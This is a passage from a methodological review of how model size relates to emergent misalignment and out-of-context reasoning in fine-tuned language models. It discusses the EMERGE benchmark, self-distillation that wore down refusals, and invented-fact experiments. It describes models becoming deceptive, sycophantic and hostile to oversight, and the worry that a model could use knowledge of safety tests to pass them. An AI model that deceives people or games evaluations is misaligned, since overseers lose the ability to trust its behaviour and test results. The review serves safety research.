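Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to deal with several of these problems. It scores eight behaviours separately: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to human oversight, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Its 3,202 prompts, roughly 400 per behaviour, come from existing benchmarks, and the model answers each one ten times. EMERGE compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and reports the headroom-normalized change. It also leaves out prompts on subjects that appear in the training data, so bad medical answers don't count against a model trained on bad medical advice.

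Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a matched benign control, a second run on the same prompts with good answers. The control for insecure code is secure code, which has different prompts. All the control runs together had an average score of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful data. The content of the answers therefore causes most of the change, and fine-tuning on the same subjects alone does very little.

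The table lists the eight models by size. The last two columns give the change in the share of coherent answers and in average performance on three ability tests.

| Model | Average score | Coherent answers (points) | Ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
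| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |

Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship with size. Model family seems to matter far more. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-12B are almost the same size, but their scores differ by 0.345.

Only two pairs of models let us compare sizes within one family and generation. The Gemma-3 scores are practically equal, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the Qwen3 pair, the smaller model scores higher, the opposite of what Chua and colleagues found for the same two sizes.

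Headroom normalization favours the small models on some behaviours. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B hallucinated on 46% of the relevant prompts and Gemma-3-12B on 32%. Fine-tuning raised these rates by similar amounts, 15.3 and 14.0 points, but the normalized scores are 0.271 and 0.200. For deception, normalization reverses the order of two models. Qwen3-8B's rate rose by 17.8 points and Gemma-4-31B's by 12.3, but Gemma-4-31B has the higher normalized score, 0.425 against 0.408, because it started at 70%.

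However, the overall null result also holds without the formula. A simple average of the raw changes over the eight behaviours is 15.3 points for Gemma-3-4B and 15.9 for Gemma-3-12B, and 17.3 for Qwen3-8B and 14.9 for Qwen3-32B, so the order within each pair is the same as with the formula.

The comparison is cleaner for hostility to human oversight, because all the models started at or very near zero and the formula changes almost nothing. Size makes hardly any difference to these scores, which are 0.254 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.241 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.235 for Qwen3-8B and 0.244 for Qwen3-32B.

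### What happens to incoherent answers

Discarding incoherent answers keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment, but the reported rate then covers only the remaining answers, which may not be typical.

Suppose a small model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are misaligned and 30 are incoherent. If 20 answers are both, a filter that removes incoherent answers leaves 10 misaligned answers out of 70, or 14%. If only 5 are both, it leaves 25 out of 70, or 36%. A large model with 30 misaligned answers out of 100 and no incoherent ones would score 30%. The filter can therefore make the small model look better or worse than the large one, although both gave misaligned answers equally often before filtering.

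This could matter a lot for the Qwen3 pair, because Qwen3-8B lost twice as many coherent answers as Qwen3-32B. The rough estimates below come from the published averages and assume that the models were fully coherent before fine-tuning. Counting the discarded answers as harmless reduces the average rise from 17 to 8 points for Qwen3-8B and from 15 to 11 for Qwen3-32B, so the larger model then has the larger rise. In the Gemma-3 pair, the same step gives 9 points for the 4B model and 11 for the 12B. Counting every discarded answer as misaligned instead gives about 35 points for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Qwen3-32B, and nearly equal rises for the two Gemma-3 models.

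Neither extreme is likely, but the order of the Qwen3 pair clearly depends on this choice. A company that wants to know how often its users will receive harmful answers should count all answers, while a researcher who wants to know what the model does when it is working properly should count only the coherent ones. Publishing both rates, along with the share of coherent answers at each size, would let readers see whether a trend depends on the filter.

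Domingues and colleagues checked whether the filter had changed which prompts they were comparing. They recalculated the scores using only prompts with usable answers both before and after fine-tuning, and the results correlated perfectly with the original ones. This rules out a mismatch in the prompts but does not show how the discarded answers would have affected the scores.

### Lost ability that looks like misalignment

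Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, and some tests count this as bad behaviour. EMERGE grades hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination against a reference answer. A model that can no longer produce the right answer may fail those tests without having become less honest. If small models forget more, they will seem to generalize more broadly than they do.

In the Gemma-3 pair, the 4B model lost 5.9 points on the ability tests while the 12B model gained 1.3, so some of the 4B model's score may reflect lost ability. Removing that part would turn a tie between the two models into a slight upward trend with size.

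Across all the runs, though, changes in ability explain little. The strongest correlation between ability and any of the four reference-based behaviours is −0.27, for hallucination. Training on harmful data lowered ability by 1.4 points on average and training on the benign controls raised it by 0.1, a small difference compared with the gap in the two groups' scores.

The evidence is mixed on whether Qwen3-8B's lead over Qwen3-32B partly reflects knowledge lost during fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scores higher on all four reference-based behaviours, which account for about 85% of its total lead, while Qwen3-32B scores slightly higher on three of the other four (abuse, hostility to oversight and help with weapons). Neither model lost any measured ability, but the ability tests cover school science, arithmetic and following instructions, so they could miss a loss of the general knowledge that many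 hallucination prompts require. Testing that knowledge before and after fine-tuning would show whether its loss explains part of the smaller model's lead.

### Judges, cut-offs and small sets of questions

The choice of judge and cut-off can change a misalignment rate more than threefold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored answers from earlier fine-tuning experiments. The rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer that scored exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned. The second choice matters if a judge gives many answers exactly that score.

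A strict judge won't create a false size trend if it is equally strict with every model. The risk of a false trend is greatest when a comparison combines rates from several papers, as the case for larger models partly does. If one team measures a rate of 13% for a 70B model and another measures 4% for an 8B model, the whole difference could come from how they scored the answers.

Even within one study, a cut-off may affect model sizes unequally. For example, a large model's bad advice might be detailed and score 20 out of 100 for alignment, while a small model's is vague and scores 35. With the usual cut-off of 30, only the large model's advice counts as misaligned, but with a cut-off of 40, both models' advice does. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges score small models' answers this way, but comparing the full distribution of scores at each size would be an easy check.

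EMERGE is fairly robust to these choices. Domingues and colleagues used two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, which ranked the eight models in the same order. They avoided most ties at the cut-off by averaging over all the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. They also tried fifteen combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment. The two Gemma-3 models swapped places in seven of them because their scores were so close, while Qwen3-8B stayed above Qwen3-32B in all fifteen.

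Two judges can agree and both be wrong. The judges' agreement with each other was high, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.60. Part of that gap arises because the sample the human annotated deliberately included many difficult cases. For deception, which showed the largest change in nine of the thirteen datasets, the figures were only 0.44 and 0.36.

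There is also some doubt about what the deception prompts measure. They come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to deny something it has been told is true. Gupta and colleagues object that MASK relies on role-play and so confuses deception with ordinary instruction-following. A model that follows instructions better could then start with a higher deception rate. That would leave the rate less room to increase, so the same rise in points would produce a higher normalized score. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest example, since it has the highest starting rate and scores below 0.07 on every other behaviour.

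Small question sets are another problem. According to Gupta and colleagues, many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Sampling hundreds of answers to each question reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't make the questions more varied. If a large model gives misaligned answers to only one of eight questions, 40% of the time, and a small model gives none, their overall rates are 5% and 0%, and the size trend depends entirely on that one question.

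Short question sets are still useful for ranking models. Domingues and colleagues tested all their fine-tuned models on the eight original emergent misalignment questions, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.88 with the one from the full benchmark. But the short set missed much of what had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the median gap on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28. The researchers also didn't ask the models the eight questions before fine-tuning, so those rates are absolute rather than changes from a baseline.

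A low rate of misaligned answers may not be specific to harmful training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on crude toilet humour, both harmless but unusual. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. A study that finds a rate of 5% in a small model and 15% in a large one should therefore also train both on unusual but harmless data. If that data also has a stronger effect on the large model, part of the size trend reflects a general sensitivity to unusual training.

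### Could undertraining hide a trend?

EMERGE's peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ may be too low for some of its models, which would then have changed too little to show an effect of size. The rate falls linearly from that peak, so its average over the run is only about half as high.

Insecure code is the most suspicious case. After training on it, the eight models' average misalignment rate on the eight original questions rounded to 0.00, so no single model can have exceeded about 4%. A trend would be hard to see in rates that low. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment from insecure code appeared late in training, so EMERGE's training may well have stopped before it appeared. It is also possible that most of these models resist this dataset, or that the eight questions don't detect the change.

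Scores on the full benchmark changed after training on insecure code, including an average rise of 0.18 in discrimination. But the insecure code dataset is the only one without a prompt-matched control. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 overall after training on secure code, while no other control run exceeded 0.090. Some of the change may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

Undertraining is a less convincing explanation for other data. The table gives the two within-family pairs' results on EMERGE's check of whether models learned the behaviour they were trained on.

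| Model | Hallucination after training on it | Sycophancy after training on it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |

All four models learned a good deal. Qwen3-32B learned both behaviours slightly better than Qwen3-8B, so weaker learning doesn't explain its lower average score. Matching the two on learning would, if anything, widen Qwen3-8B's lead. The Gemma-3 models show no consistent difference in learning, since each learned one behaviour much better than the other model did.

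These checks are weak because excluding subjects that appear in the training data left few test questions. The other eleven datasets have no measure of learning. Comparing models that learned the same amount could still reveal a trend in some of them.

EMERGE also doesn't measure random variation between training runs. It trained each model only once on each dataset, so its confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. Averaging over thirteen datasets reduces the effect of run-to-run variation. If repeating a run changed its score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard deviation of about $0.1\sqrt{2/13} = 0.039$, which matches the observed difference between the Qwen3 models. If the standard deviation of a single run were 0.03, the observed difference would be more than three times what chance typically produces. Repeated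 runs are needed to tell which figure is closer.

A follow-up could address most of this with about as many runs as the original 104. It would train the two Gemma-3 and two Qwen3 models on three datasets, at three learning rates and with three seeds, for a total of 108 runs. It would also test each model on held-out prompts from its training domain, to check whether the larger model in each pair generalizes more broadly when both have the same in-domain rate.

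### A size trend under self-distillation

Another experiment on Qwen3 models, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), found a strong trend in the opposite direction. It used self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. After each update, the student becomes the next teacher.

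The training used 20 harmful requests, which the models initially refused or answered safely. The cue for the size comparison was the single word "Excellent", and this harmless praise eventually broke down the refusals. Qwen3-14B's compliance with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. They report that the rise in compliance grew steadily with size. The 32B model's compliance rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, while the 0.6B model's compliance fell.

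The smaller models tended to comply more before training, so they had less room to rise, which must account for part of this trend. A model that starts above 36% on SORRY-Bench can't rise by 64 points. Qwen3-14B starts at 31%, so several of the smaller models may well start above 36%. Qwen3-14B rose 66 points, to 97%, which is slightly more than the 32B model's rise, so the trend may also flatten among the largest models as they approach 100%.

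Limited headroom can make a rise in compliance smaller but can't turn it into a fall, so it doesn't explain the 0.6B result. The researchers report each model at the checkpoint with the highest combined score for harmful behaviour on a validation set. If they applied that rule at every size, the 0.6B model became less compliant even at the checkpoint that scored as most harmful.

The rule can also bias the comparison. The paper excluded any checkpoint at which more than 5% of the answers had degenerated into nonsense or endless repetition, which is in effect a coherence filter on whole models. Long self-distillation eventually causes this breakdown. If small models break down sooner, they have fewer eligible checkpoints and less chance to reach a high score. The paper lists learning rates only for the 14B models, so it isn't clear whether every size had a suitable one.

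The choice of test may also affect the comparison, because SORRY-Bench measures whether the model complied, whereas StrongREJECT measures how harmful the answer is. A larger model can probably write more useful instructions when it complies, so its rise on StrongREJECT may partly reflect ability. Qwen3-14B also served as the StrongREJECT judge, so it scored its own answers and those of related models.

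The size trend doesn't carry over easily to ordinary narrow fine-tuning, where every model trains on the same answers. In self-distillation, each model generates its own answers, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that larger models react more strongly to the cue and so get a stronger training signal. If so, model size and the strength of the training signal increase together. When the researchers fine-tuned the 14B models on a fixed set of their initial safe answers, compliance fell slightly, so the effect depends on the repeated loop. The test is also closer to the training domain than most tests of breadth, since both consist of harmful requests.

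Starting behaviour can vary with size within a single model family, so a study comparing sizes should report how often each model showed the behaviour before fine-tuning. The trend with size can also reverse under different training. Qwen3-8B changed more than Qwen3-32B in EMERGE but less under self-distillation, so neither result supports a general rule about which size changes more.

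## Using facts learned in fine-tuning: separating recall from inference

Fine-tuning models on an invented fact avoids many of the problems with measuring misalignment. No model knows the fact beforehand, so models of every size score near zero at the start, and it is usually easy to tell whether an answer uses the fact correctly. The experimenter can also ask for the fact directly, which tests whether a model has learned it separately from whether the model can use it.

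Out-of-context reasoning means using information learned in training to answer a prompt that does not contain it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Taken out of context* because they worried that a model might learn how a safety test works from papers in its training data, then use that knowledge to pass, even though the prompt never mentions the papers. The claim that out-of-context reasoning improves with model size originated with their experiments.

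### Acting as a chatbot known only from its description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The fine-tuning data described these tasks but contained no examples of the seven chatbots doing them. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and gave an input, such as a question about the weather. The model had to respond as that chatbot would.

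After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the 175B version of GPT-3 gave the right kind of response at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when ChatGPT rewrote each description in 300 different ways, and was 37% in runs that also included three extra chatbots, each with 50 worked examples.

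The table gives results from those fuller runs for six base models. The LLaMA totals and the last column are averages of the published task scores.

| Model | All seven tasks | Fixed phrase (Quokka) | Calling codes | Antonyms | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3 curie (6.7B) | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 8% |
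| GPT-3 davinci (175B) | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 76% | 0% | 51% | 7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 98% | 0% | 31% | 9% |

Accuracy clearly rises with model size in GPT-3. But calling codes and antonyms account for nearly three-quarters of the rise from the smallest model to the largest, and both tasks need knowledge that a small model may lack. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code will fail to give it as Aardvark, even if it has learned that Aardvark answers with calling codes. All four GPT-3 sizes scored zero on answering in German.

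The LLaMA trend is very weak. The larger model leads by about one point, but without the fixed phrase the smaller model leads 13% to 11%.

Berglund and colleagues checked the GPT-3 trend with other prompts. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size for five of the seven formats they tried. The other two formats put a worked example before the question, which kept accuracy at or below 8% for every model, with no steady trend across sizes.

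The trend also appeared on a second set of tasks, chosen partly because curie did well on them when the instructions were in the prompt. This is a sensible way to avoid impossible tasks, but the two smaller models may still have been unable to do the tasks that curie could.

### Recall, task ability and use

A small model could fail as Pangolin for three quite different reasons. It may not have learned the description, it may be unable to do the task, or it may know the description and be able to do the task but not connect the two. As a rough approximation,

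$$p_{\text{out}} \approx R \times C \times U$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy in the chatbot test, $R$ is the share of descriptions that the model can recall, $C$ is its accuracy when the description is in the prompt, and $U$ is how much of that accuracy remains when the model has to supply the description from memory. Model size affects out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense only if it affects $U$.

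Berglund and colleagues measured recall with 50 prompts that had not appeared in training, counting an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords. With enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score, though larger models needed less. Poor recall therefore doesn't explain why small models acted on the descriptions less well. The task allows comparisons at matched learning, between models that recall the descriptions equally well. Those models still differed in how accurately they acted on the descriptions, unlike what Mukherjee and colleagues' shared probit line would suggest.

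The match is imperfect, however. Once every model gets the top recall score, the test can't show whether some have learned the descriptions more firmly than others. A model can also recall a description more easily when asked what Pangolin does than when asked about the weather as Pangolin.

To measure task ability, the researchers put the description in the prompt. Small models did worse on this test too, so part of the size trend has nothing to do with fine-tuning. For example, suppose a small model scores 30% and a large model scores 60% with the description in the prompt, and each keeps half of that accuracy without it. They will then score 15% and 30% in the chatbot test, and the large model will look twice as good at out-of-context reasoning even though $U$ is the same for both.

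The real results could be much like this. From the 6.7B model to the 175B model, accuracy with the description in the prompt rose by more points than accuracy without it, so better task ability could account for most or all of the rise in the chatbot test. The ratio between the two accuracies showed no consistent pattern across sizes. One weakness of this comparison is that the description was given to the original base models, along with a few examples of following instructions, rather than to the fine-tuned models.

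A harder version of the test gives even less information about the effect of model size. The prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant", for example, and the model had to combine one document stating that the company Latent made Pangolin with another stating that Pangolin speaks German. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. In tests with several prompts, GPT-3's accuracy was mostly close to zero on every task except answering in German.

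### How the sizes were trained

In the GPT-3 comparison, every model trained for one epoch on the same 3,150 documents in batches of 8, or about 394 steps, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. They set each model's learning rate to 0.4 times the rate OpenAI had used in pretraining, without knowing what that rate was. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower rates, so the smaller models probably had higher fine-tuning rates too. The researchers took these settings from an earlier, simpler version of the experiment and did not tune them for each size. A badly chosen rate could have hurt the small models' accuracy, but it can't have stopped them from learning the descriptions.

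The LLaMA models had far less training. Their batches contained 512 or 1,024 documents, depending on how many GPUs a run used, so one epoch was only three to seven steps. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and fell throughout the run. If the 13B model ran on more GPUs than the 7B model, it took about half as many steps. The LLaMA results are no real evidence for or against a size effect, because the models had so little training and differed only twofold in size.

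### Inferring a fact that no document states

The chatbot descriptions state each fact explicitly. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the task harder in *Connecting the Dots* by spreading indirect evidence across thousands of examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No single example identifies the city, but together the examples imply that it is Paris. GPT-3.5 named the city correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning.

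They compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on this task and three others:

- **Coins:** the models saw single coin flips and had to work out which coins were biased.
- **Mixture of functions:** the models saw inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions and had to identify both.
- **Parity:** the models saw whether sums of hidden variables were odd or even and had to work out each variable's value.

GPT-4 made better inferences on all four. (One sentence in the appendix names GPT-3.5 as the better model, but the main text and the results contradict it.)

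Held-out examples show how well each model learned the training task. On the distance task, GPT-4's typical error was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5, so better learning may explain its better inferences on that task. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 predicted held-out examples no better than GPT-3.5 did. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's better inferences on those tasks don't come only from better learning of the training data.

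This is good evidence, with a few complications. GPT-3.5 had learned the mixture of functions almost perfectly, so the held-out test left little room for GPT-4 to do better. Both models also exaggerated the coins' biases, expecting a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in the data to land heads more than 90% of the time.

The training settings probably didn't favour GPT-4. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned both models with the same data and settings through OpenAI's service, and had chosen those settings using GPT-3.5 alone. But as in the other comparisons of OpenAI's models, the actual learning rates and model sizes are unknown, and the researchers say only that the ability "may improve with scale".

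General ability is another possible explanation, as it was for the chatbots. GPT-3.5 couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did so very well, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to GPT-4's better general reasoning. The two models did equally well when asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. The researchers controlled for background knowledge in one place, by asking only about foods whose country GPT-3.5 could name, but those questions belong to the distance task, on which GPT-4 had also learned the training data better.

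The most useful comparison of model sizes is a small one in the appendix, where Treutlein and colleagues trained Llama 3 models of 8B and 70B parameters on the parity task, with ten runs at each size. They trained LoRA adapters at both sizes for 6,000 steps, with a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The 8B model was better at stating a hidden variable's value, while the 70B model was better at using it, for instance in a program that prints one of two words depending on the variable.

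This resembles the result for the chatbots, where small models could recall the descriptions but were worse at acting on them. It also makes it hard to argue that the 8B model was worse at inference, because a model can state the value only after working it out from the training examples. The 70B model's advantage may have been in ordinary programming.

The distinction between recall and inference also matters for emergent misalignment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a model's ability to describe its trained behaviour as another case of inferring a pattern from training examples. Betley and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment requires the model to make a similar inference, from thousands of programs to a malicious intention. The Llama 3 result is weak evidence that smaller models can make this kind of inference too.

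### Failures that have nothing to do with size

A model can also fail at out-of-context reasoning because of its adapter. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the hidden-city task and a similar hidden-function task on Gemma 3 12B. With adapters on the MLP matrices of every layer, the model made almost none of the right inferences. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, it did well on the function they tested and had some success with cities. They suggest that the smaller adapter avoids overfitting to the training examples.

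With only the standard all-layer adapter, researchers would have concluded that a 12B model can't do these tasks. If the best choice of layers to adapt changes with model size, using the same adapter for every size could easily make a poor adapter look like a lack of ability. The study tested only Gemma 3 12B, so it doesn't show whether the best choice changes with size.

Wang, Engels and colleagues also found that the single-layer adapter often added nearly the same vector to the model's internal activity whatever the input, and that training such a vector directly also produced out-of-context reasoning. They hypothesize that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk-taking, and that fine-tuning pushes its activity towards that concept. If they are right, larger models might do better because pretraining gave them clearer concepts, without being any better at reasoning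 from the fine-tuning data.

A fairly large model can also miss an inference that seems obvious to people. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples of favourite sports teams. Terry expected the version that favoured teams from coastal states to become more liberal and the version that favoured teams from the American South to become more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed in much the same way, and many of their explanations were incoherent.

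By contrast, Ye and colleagues' 1.7B model picked up its nineteenth-century persona from indirect data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that the data can matter more than a nearly twentyfold difference in model size.

### Does training data affect small and large models alike?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) present apparent evidence against a size effect. To find out whether the collections of text that lower a small model's loss also lower a large model's, they pretrained language models of 40M to 760M parameters on ten collections and measured each model's loss on six test sets.

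The losses of 57M models correlated strongly with those of 760M models across the ten collections, although the 57M models used 175 times less compute. The correlation was weaker for the 40M models on two of the six test sets, the question-answering benchmarks SQuAD and TriviaQA.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the data has an equally strong effect at both sizes. Let $x_i$ be the small model's loss after training on collection $i$ and $y_i$ the large model's. If

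$$y_i = a + b\,x_i$$

then the correlation is exactly 1 for any positive $b$. The same is true of misalignment rates. Suppose three datasets raise a small model's out-of-domain rate by 2, 4 and 6 points and a large model's by 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is perfect, but the effect on the large model is five times as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore provide evidence that small models can show which data will have the most effect on larger ones, and very little evidence about how strong the effect will be.

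Their experiments also differ considerably from fine-tuning studies. They trained every model from scratch, measured loss rather than behaviour, and their largest model is smaller than nearly all the models in the debate about breadth. Still, their finding is consistent with how well Ye and colleagues' datasets carried over from one model to five others. Someone looking for risky fine-tuning data could reasonably start with small models.

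They also found that small models' losses rose and fell with those of the large models even on some tests where the small models did no better than random guessing. The data had affected the small models in a way that accuracy didn't show. The same could be true of the chatbots, because Berglund and colleagues scored each response as right or wrong. A small model could have become fifty times more likely to answer in German and still have scored zero. Comparing the probability of the right response before and after fine-tuning would show whether small models fail to use the descriptions or use them too weakly to change their answers.

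### What remains at equal recall

At least in GPT-3, larger models still have an advantage when recall is equal, but nobody has shown that this would hold if the models were also equally good at the tasks. The GPT-4 results suggest that it might, but GPT-4 was a newer and generally more capable model. In the Llama 3 results, where the sizes are known, the larger model did better on some questions and the smaller one on others.

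A better test would teach the descriptions of the invented chatbots to several model sizes from one family, with a suitable learning rate for each. The Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B would be a good choice because they had similar post-training. Each model would train until it recalled, say, 80% of the descriptions, so that they don't all reach the top of the scale. The researchers would then keep only the questions that every size answers correctly with the description in the prompt. If the 14B model still gave the right response more often than the 0.6B model when neither had the description in the prompt, size would affect out-of-context reasoning in a way that neither recall nor task ability explains.
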